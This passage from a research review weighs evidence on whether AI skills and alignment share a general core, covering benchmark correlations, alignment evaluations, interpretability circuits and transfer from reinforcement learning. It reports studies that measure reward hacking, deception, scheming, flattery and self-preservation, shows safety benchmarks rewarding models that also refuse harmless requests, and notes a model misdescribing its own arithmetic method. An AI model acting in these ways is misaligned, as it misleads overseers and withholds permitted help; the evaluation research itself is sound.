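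He also argues that skills trade off against each other once the general component is set aside. When he removed it from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the method would produce this result even if skills did not trade off. If five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model above zero on one test has to be below zero on another. This gives an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with programming.

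### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which capability scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves them all. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, but scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them all. AI history offers examples of both. Early large language models, trained on general web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks, whereas AlphaGo played go better than any person but could do nothing else.

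Epoch AI says benchmark scores would look roughly the same whether one general ability determines performance across tasks or the correlation between scores is contingent. The Claude component is slight evidence that the correlation is contingent, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance across tasks. Even this evidence is not decisive, because the specialised data could also be producing broad improvement.

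It would be better to test whether scores on a benchmark for something unusual follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of test.

If capability is a patchwork too, alignment scores might rise together as strongly as capability scores do, provided developers invested as much in good conduct as they do in coding and mathematics.

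The general component might also mostly measure model size. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined open models' results on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then estimated each model's expected score on each task from its number of weights, and correlated only the differences between actual and expected scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48. If all 19 tasks were equally correlated, that would lower the first component's share of the variance from about 66 to about 51 per cent.

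Kearns argues that the dominant factor in studies of this kind is a proxy for scale. In an ordinary factor analysis, a relative of component analysis that allows for measurement error, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. Model size explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns used a proposed statistical model that includes size, two factors accounting for 41 and 36 per cent replaced the dominant one.

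However, the new model also rescales the scores, because accuracy levels off near its limits. Kearns tried a version with the rescaling but without size, and its two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent. The rescaling therefore broke up the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence that size matters, but three-quarters of the correlation remains.

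Release dates have a similar effect. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. This fell to 77 per cent after he subtracted the improvement over time from each benchmark. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, so improvement over time explains only part of the pattern.

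The correlation that remains after these corrections may not come from a general core. The number of weights is an incomplete measure of scale, since two networks of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text. Some developers may also have better data in every field. The scores still show that a model's skill at one task is related to its skill at others.

### Alignment scores

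Scores on alignment tests can rise together simply because many of the tests partly measure capability. Ren and colleagues warned of this in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. As Petrova and Burden (2026) recount in *Pressure Reveals Character*, Ren and colleagues showed that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. One example is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about whether a model repeats falsehoods. A model that knows more will tend to do better on it, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in knowledge as progress in safety. But scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical conduct in text-based games, correlated negatively with capability.

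Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI accounted for this problem in Appendix A of their paper on training for beneficial traits. They collected the scores of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations. The evaluations covered reward hacking, deception, scheming, factual accuracy, health advice, flattery and other subjects, and a higher score always meant better conduct. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. To estimate the effect of chance, the researchers shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times. In 95 per cent of the shuffles, the average correlation was between −0.019 and 0.029. The observed average is very low, but it lies above this range and so is probably not due to chance.

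The first principal component accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 per cent in the shuffled data. The shuffled figures are high because there are so few models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that *n* models can reveal at most *n* − 1 dimensions. Thirteen models therefore have at most 12 components, however many tests they take, and the largest must account for at least a twelfth of the variance. With an unlimited number of models, the first component of 33 unrelated tests would account for only 3 per cent.

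The two results for alignment do not fit the picture of one weak influence spread evenly over all the tests. If all 33 evaluations correlated at 0.107, the first component's share would be

(1 + 32 × 0.107) / 33 = 0.134,

or 13 per cent, less than half the actual figure. Some groups of evaluations must therefore agree strongly while others are unrelated or opposed. Jagadeesh and colleagues found such groups. A public test of whether models admit that a question has no answer agreed with an internal test of how they handle missing information, and two tests of flattery also agreed. But EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks did not correlate strongly, although both are meant to measure reward hacking.

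Many of the evaluations most closely associated with the first component concern honesty. They include tests of deception, factual accuracy, harmful flattery and false claims to have had real-world experiences. This looks more like one broad trait, with many other behaviours outside it, than a unified alignment or 33 separate habits.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the component could predict new scores by leaving out one evaluation at a time, calculating the component from the rest, and using it to rank the models on the missing evaluation. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.288, well above the chance range of about −0.10 to 0.10. That correlation accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in rank, so a model's scores on other alignment tests only weakly predict how it will do on a new one.

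To remove the influence of capability, Jagadeesh and colleagues averaged each model's results on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. They then subtracted the part of each alignment score that this average predicted. The mean correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, which was still above chance, and the correlation in the leave-one-out test fell from 0.288 to 0.165. Much of what the alignment scores had in common was therefore linked to capability. The first component's share hardly changed, at 28.8 per cent, because it is a share of only the variation that remains. They limit their conclusion to this set of models.

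Petrova and Burden reached a very different result with 24 models from nine providers. They wrote and collected 904 scenarios that put models under pressure, for example by having a user claim expert credentials while defending a bad business plan. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours in six categories, including honesty, manipulation and willingness to accept correction. The first component explained 60.2 per cent of the variance, and Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment may be as unified as capability. Self-preservation was the one clear exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on alignment in general.

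Their general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so capability could account for about half of its variation (0.72² = 0.52). The range of models tested makes this more likely. The sample runs from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model to Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading systems of the time, and a small model may fail a difficult scenario because it loses track of what is happening.

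A single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also scored every behaviour. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain style of answer, models that write in that style will gain on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.84 between the judge's scores and those of human raters on 50 scenarios. But the judge and the raters seldom agreed on which faults an answer contained, with agreement of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

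Correlations between alignment scores can also have either a deep or a contingent explanation. A company that takes safety seriously may train its models separately against flattery, manipulation and jailbreaks, and they will then do well on all three without having a common disposition behind them. Such differences between companies would raise the correlations in Petrova and Burden's sample but would not affect the OpenAI sample, where every model comes from the same company.

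### Refusal as a source of agreement

Scores on alignment tests can also rise together because the tests reward the same crude behaviour. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models with complete results on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent.

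Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and their scores correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with a benchmark of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, so models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. A model could score well on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench just by being quick to refuse. This is the kind of shallow rule the patchwork view describes, and it can produce a very high correlation between safety benchmarks. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

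Grading methods may explain part of this grouping. All four benchmarks in the refusal group used language models as judges. Only the two benchmarks that define contextual harm graded answers by searching for set wording. Benchmarks that share a grading method also share its errors, so their scores can correlate more strongly than the behaviours they test do.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited safety tests for AI agents on a panel of 18 models. Its first component explained 48.7 per cent of the variance, about the same share as Epoch AI's, but the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and a standard comparison with random data supported no factors. With only a few tests, a component can explain nearly half the variance and still mean very little. This one combined two measures of capability with resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, and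 models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on avoiding harmful tasks. The paper therefore does not infer a general safety factor.

### Why 0.73 and 0.107 are not comparable

Epoch AI's median correlation for capability is about seven times the average that Jagadeesh and colleagues found for alignment. But the samples differ in ways that would produce a gap even if capability and alignment were equally unified, so the comparison doesn't directly support a general core of capabilities and a patchwork of alignment heuristics.

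The Epoch AI and OpenAI samples also differ in the range of models they cover. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores tend to correlate more strongly when the models tested span a wide range of release dates. One of its measures includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test of ability. The OpenAI sample contains only fairly recent models from one developer, which share methods and probably much of their training data. Because these models differ less from each other, measurement error affects their order more.

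Statisticians describe the effect of such accidents with a test's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models rather than noise. The correlation that researchers observe is approximately

true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose honesty and resistance to reward hacking have a true correlation of 0.5, and each test has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.25. With 33 tests of this reliability, and the same true correlation between every pair, measurement error alone would lower the first component's share of the variance from 52 to 27 per cent.

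Reliability depends on the sample of models as well as the test. If real differences between models have a variance of 9 and the noise has a variance of 1, the reliability is 9/10. If the same test is given to more similar models, whose real differences have a variance of 1, the reliability falls to 1/2. Reliability also falls when scores cluster near a test's maximum. Petrova and Burden found that many models were already near the maximum for avoiding harmful content and for not hiding their abilities.

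Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.107 only if both tests had a reliability of about 0.21, meaning that nearly four-fifths of the variation in their scores was random. That could happen on a test where almost every model gets full marks, but it is unlikely on all 33. A true correlation of 0.2 with reliabilities of 0.5 is a more plausible explanation of the average, and would mean that the tests have little in common.

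Alignment tests also vary more than capability tests. Capability benchmarks mostly require an answer or a program that a machine can check. The alignment evaluations in the OpenAI sample range from realistic conversations to deliberately artificial stress tests, and they use many kinds of grader. A model may do badly on one test because it misunderstands the format, which would lower that test's correlation with every other test. Petrova and Burden removed most of this variety by using one scoring scale and one judge, which probably helps explain why their first component was more than twice as large.

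A fairer comparison would use the same models for both kinds of test and repeat each test to measure its reliability. Jagadeesh and colleagues already have results from three capability benchmarks for their 13 models, but combined them into a single score. If a few dozen capability tests on those models also had an average correlation near 0.1, the narrow sample would be enough to explain the low figure for alignment. If the average were 0.6 or 0.7, alignment would be less unified than capability in these models, though unequal investment could still be the reason.

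## What models' circuits show about their capabilities

Test scores alone cannot show whether a model has one general core or many separate skills, so researchers also study the model's internal computations. If a core exists, the parts of the model used for one task should do similar work in others.

### Finding a circuit by switching parts off

A transformer language model consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one place in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each place. Each MLP contains thousands of small units called neurons. The heads and MLPs are arranged in layers, and each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input.

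Researchers often find the parts of a model that matter by activation patching, which swaps activity between two runs. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. Researchers run it on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and record the activity of every part. Then they run the first problem again, but give one attention head the activity it had during the second. If 158 becomes much less likely and 38 more likely, the head carries information that the answer depends on. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons this way would take too long, so large studies estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a part's activity changed slightly.

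Researchers then test whether the parts they have found are sufficient and necessary. To switch a part off, they set its activity to zero or to its average over many prompts. A circuit is sufficient if the model still works when everything outside the circuit is off. The usual measure, faithfulness, is

(score with only the circuit − score with everything off) / (score of the full model − score with everything off).

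If the full model scores 1.0, the circuit alone scores 0.9 and the model with everything off scores 0.2, faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2), or about 0.88. A circuit is necessary if the model fails without it. Removing any large piece of a network does some harm, so a careful test also compares the damage with that from removing a random set of parts of the same size.

### One algorithm in a small network

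The clearest case of a network finding a general method comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, with fewer than 250,000 weights, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of these right by memorising them, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

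By then the network had a method that worked for every sum. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their angles. A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of the wrapping. For inputs *a* and *b*, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* is a whole number that sets how quickly the angle changes. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With only one value of *k*, some wrong answers also come very close to 1, so the network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 for *k* = 14 but −0.99 for *k* = 35. If all five count equally, its total is 1.4, while the correct answer's total is 5.

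Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies sharply increased the network's errors, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 per cent.

The researchers also tracked how the method developed. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it built the circular method alongside the memorised answers, but its results on new sums hardly changed. They improved sharply only in the last phase, when the network shed the memorised answers. This happened because training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The general method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so the penalty favoured it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the switch. This fits the earlier argument that one rule can take fewer resources than many separate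 habits, but it also shows that training has to penalise the use of extra resources before the network adopts the rule.

The experiment shows that training can replace memorised cases with one algorithm for a whole task, but not that one mechanism can serve several tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the Fourier transform behind the circular method is specific to modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same kind of representation in two-layer networks without attention, so the method does not depend on one design. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers got different circuits for the same task by changing the training settings. Nanda and colleagues also warn that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

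### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and they seem to arrive at a different solution. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with about 6 to 70 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They tested the models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 300. In Llama3-8B they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads move the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. Only 200 neurons in each of those blocks, about 1.5 per cent, are needed for good results.

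Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to a remainder, to a digit in a certain position or to two equal numbers. Together, such rules can identify 158 as the answer even though no single rule can. Suppose that one rule favours answers between 150 and 180, another even numbers, another numbers ending in 8, and another numbers with 5 as the tens digit. If each rule adds one point to every number it favours, 158 gets four points and every other number gets at most three.

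Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of the important neurons as rules of this sort. They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. It did not collapse, because the remaining rules still made the right answer more likely. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from rules that did not apply.

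An algorithm took over later in training in the small network, but Nikankin and colleagues found no such change in Pythia-6.9B. They examined saved versions of the model from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000, and it relied on heuristics throughout, gradually acquiring the final set. However, the finished model got only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right, so its history doesn't show what happens when a model masters arithmetic. Llama3-70B is better evidence because it got 97 per cent of additions and 99 per cent of subtractions right. Removing the relevant heuristics reduced its performance more than Pythia's or GPT-J's, so high accuracy on familiar sums evidently does not require a single algorithm.

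The two mechanisms have features in common. The small network also adds up votes, one from each of its five frequencies, and some of Llama's rules are periodic too, such as one for answers divisible by 8. The important difference is that each frequency applies to every sum, whereas most heuristics apply only to some. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule by looking at neurons, so they could have missed a pattern that people do not easily recognise. The models also read each of these numbers as a single unit of text, or token. The researchers say that a model which reads digits separately might work differently, because the methods people learn at school depend on separate digits.

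In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company released in October 2024, performs an addition. They built an approximate copy of the model's MLP layers from units called features, which often correspond to a recognisable concept, and used the copy to follow the steps between prompt and answer.

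The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. The model then gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its response described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The trace had the same features as before, and they found no sign of the school method in it.

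### Whether different tasks use the same parts

These studies each look at how a model does one kind of task, but a general core would also have to serve tasks with little in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights each. The tasks are addition, Boolean logic, working out who received something in a sentence, a multiple-choice task about copying colours, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

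For each task, Li and Subramani estimated which parts of a model mattered most on each of 1,000 examples, and kept the top 10 per cent for each example. The task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual neurons. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components and at least 229,000 neurons. They then set each circuit's activity to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

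Their main measure was the specificity gap. For addition, this was the accuracy lost on addition when they removed the addition circuit, minus the average loss on addition when they removed each of the other five circuits. If those losses were 60 and 59 points, the gap would be 1 point, and the addition circuit would be hardly more important to addition than the others. The table gives results for two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP, and its recurrence figures are medians.

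| Parts in the circuit | Method | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Whole components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The results for whole components look like evidence for a core. The same heads and blocks recur across examples, and removing another task's circuit harms a task about as much as removing its own. The results for neurons look more like a patchwork. Removing a task's own neurons harms it far more than removing another task's, but few of those neurons recur even between examples of the same task. Both patterns appear in the same models on the same tasks, so whether the evidence favors a core or a patchwork depends on the size of the parts that researchers compare.

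The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to find it. EAP-IG and RelP often identified different components for the same task. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no parts in common, their circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a general core from any single map of a model.

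### Why a shared part need not be a shared algorithm

Removing one component may disrupt several tasks even if the model otherwise does them in different ways. An addition task and a science question, for example, may both need a component that reads words or tracks their positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, whatever the task. A model may need such components for every task even if they do none of the reasoning.

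A large component can also contain separate groups of neurons for different tasks. If 100 neurons in a block help with addition and another 100 help with science questions, removing the block will damage both. This would explain why the overlap mostly disappears when researchers look at individual neurons instead of blocks. Even a single neuron can take part in unrelated computations, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

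Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a search can easily produce a circuit that looks general. They studied GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and two models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights. Their tasks included addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a particular box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than switching everything off. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

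Rai and colleagues then searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. The search mostly joined the two tasks' separate circuits together. Of the resulting connections, 15 per cent came only from the addition circuit, 55 per cent came only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28 per cent belonged to both. The combined circuit's scores of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding are therefore weak evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

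These results may be compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that component circuits are not specific to a task, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies ran different tests. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and tested whether other tasks depended on it. Rai and colleagues kept only a circuit and tested whether it was enough for another task. Both results would hold if two tasks depend on many of the same blocks but need different connections between them. A general core would have to carry out the same useful computation in every task's circuit, not just appear in each one.

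Rai and colleagues also found that circuits vary within a task. They changed a task's wording, complexity or subject matter and looked for a new circuit each time. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on both variants. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found by asking about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question, but only 0.27 on the same question about the eighth object. Even in a simple task, what people regard as one skill may be several mechanisms.

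Some shared parts of a model perform the same operation in many settings. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier appearance of the current token and helps the model predict the token that followed it. If a story mentions "Mrs Dalloway" once, the head can help complete the name when "Mrs" appears again, and it can do the same with a variable in a program. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) cites evidence that induction heads appear in models of different sizes and develop similarly during training.

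In his own experiment, Trott studied a simpler component, attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one. He examined four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights, and nine training runs of each from different random starting points. These heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every size, though their positions in the network varied. Larger models developed them earlier and more strongly. Training therefore reliably produces some general-purpose tools, but they are much simpler than the problem-solving core that Soares and Yudkowsky describe, and a model could combine the same tools differently for each task.

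### The same sum in numbers and in words

If the parts of a model that two tasks share help it solve both, a model that uses more shared parts should transfer its skill between the tasks better. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Each model received 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats: numerals, English words, Spanish words and Italian words, after seeing one worked example in the relevant format.

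The researchers defined each format's circuit as the 1 per cent of neurons that mattered most for that format. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
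| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the numeral and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. For Italian, the share is about an eighth. Both overlaps are well above the roughly 0.005 expected for two random sets of this size. The correlation for Italian was not statistically significant.

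With only 13 models, these correlations could have another cause, since a generally better model might have more overlap and also get more sums right without one causing the other. De Varda and colleagues therefore also compared sums within each model. In English, 12 of the 13 models used the numeral circuit significantly more on sums they got right than on sums they got wrong, as did 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Models almost always failed when they hardly used the circuit, and were more likely to succeed when they used it, though they still made some errors. Swapping activity in the circuit's neurons confirmed that they had a causal role.

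This result is mixed evidence for a core. It supports the view that a skill carries over to a new format when the model uses the same neurons for both, and a core would need this kind of transfer on a much larger scale. But a person who can add 44 and 22 can also add "forty-four" and "twenty-two", and most of these models could not do so reliably. Some of their errors may come from misreading the number words rather than adding incorrectly, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. De Varda and colleagues also say that they can measure whether two formats use the same neurons, but cannot tell what those neurons compute. Similar studies of unrelated skills, along with behavioural tests of whether training one skill improves another, would be more informative about a core.

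### Features that work across settings

Lindsey and colleagues went further than counting shared parts and could often identify what a part did. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was active in many texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. The model used the addition feature to predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

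A heuristic can therefore perform a narrow computation and still have a wide range of uses. This feature handles only one pair of final digits, but the model applies it in sums, tables of costs, astronomical records and citations, and can use the result of an addition as a step in a longer calculation. A large set of such reusable pieces could perform well in many new situations even if no single mechanism controlled them all. So evidence that models use heuristics is weak evidence that their skills will fail outside training.

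A model can also use the same internal concepts in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, and separate features to set the language of the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a suitable synonym in each language, although the new features had to be several times stronger than normal.

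The sharing was only partial. Of 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. English also had stronger direct connections to the output. In a broader test with paragraphs on many subjects, translations of the same text shared more features in the middle layers than near the input or output. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese. This suggests that bigger models may unify more of what they learn, but the comparison covers only two models.

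Anthropic has not published the number of weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it is hard to compare with the open models. Lindsey and colleagues also report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. If shared mechanisms are easier to recognise than tangled ones, the published cases will make the model look more unified than it is.

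In the same study, the researchers also looked at planning, which is closer than arithmetic to what Soares means by general capability. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the last word of the second line are sometimes active before it begins that line. The researchers inserted features for a different last word in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time, often changing the rest of the line to fit. The model clearly plans ahead in these poems. To establish a general core, researchers would have to show that the machinery behind this planning also helps the model to repair a program or design an experiment, and that removing it damages all of these abilities but not simpler skills such as reading.

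## How far training in one skill improves others

If a model's skills depend on a general core, training that strengthens the core should also help with tasks the training didn't include. Researchers can check this without looking inside the model by training it on one subject and testing it on others.

### How a transfer experiment works

To measure transfer, researchers make several copies of one model and train each on a different subject. They then give the copies and the original the same tests. A copy's gain on its own subject shows that the training worked, and its gains on the other subjects measure transfer. Every copy should get the same number of examples and the same computing power, so that extra training alone cannot explain a gain.

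Even with equal training, a gain can be misleading. Most experiments start from a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to answer questions in a set format. Almost any further training teaches it to put its answer where the grader checks, so its scores can jump on every test even if its reasoning has not improved. The training may also just bring out what the model had already learned in pretraining.

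### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most models that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other domains. Models trained with RL carried their gains over better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers.

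The models also differed in size, design and data, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights. They trained one copy with RL, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions to the same problems, and the researchers trained other copies on the solutions with correct answers. The table gives percentage scores for the original, the RL copy and a copy trained on solutions with long reasoning.

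| Test | Subject | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
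| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Recognising made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods taught the model a great deal of mathematics, but the fine-tuned copy lost a quarter of its programming score and nearly all of its score on made-up claims. The RL copy lost nothing on these tests. Huan and colleagues argue that RL disturbs a model less than fine-tuning does. When they compared internal activity before and after training, the average shift on mathematics was 8.5 for the RL copy and 19.2 for the fine-tuned one. But on tests that need little reasoning, where the scores differ most, the shifts were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2), so the size of the shift can't fully explain the difference in scores.

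The researchers measure transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics, then multiplying by 100. The RL copy gets 79.6 for other reasoning tests and 29.3 for the rest, but each figure depends heavily on one test. The copy's ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511 per cent, and excluding that test lowers the 79.6 to about 15. Excluding CoQA lowers the 29.3 to about 5. A third copy, which learned from solutions without long reasoning, improved only from 13 to 16 on AIME 2024 but still reached 69.3 on ACPBench. The training probably taught all three copies more about answering ACPBench's questions than about planning. The RL copy's 11-point gain in programming is better evidence of transfer.

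### Which subjects benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, varied the subject of both the training and the tests. They used RL to train separate copies of two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, giving each copy 3,000 examples from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, in which the model works out what a short program does without running it. They trained each copy until scores stopped rising, to reduce the effect of learning the answer format.

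Mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on their own examples. Even in mathematics and code, the easier tests gained most from other domains, and AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench gained much less. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles about abstract rules, hardly gained. The larger model showed much the same pattern.

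Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models' pretraining included so much mathematics, code and science that almost any RL could bring out those skills. They cite Shao and colleagues, who found that mathematics scores rose even when the rewards were random or known to be wrong. If wrong rewards can raise a mathematics score, a rise in that score after training on logic puzzles is weak evidence that logic and mathematics share a mechanism.

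One way to check whether RL taught a model something new is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with a version trained on all six domains once each had 64 attempts, so the original could already find those answers, though less reliably. On Zebra Puzzle, in which the solver works out a grid of facts from clues, the trained version solved problems that the original did not, so RL apparently taught it something new. The trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its original on AIME at every number of attempts, which may mean that bigger models gain more from the same kind of training.

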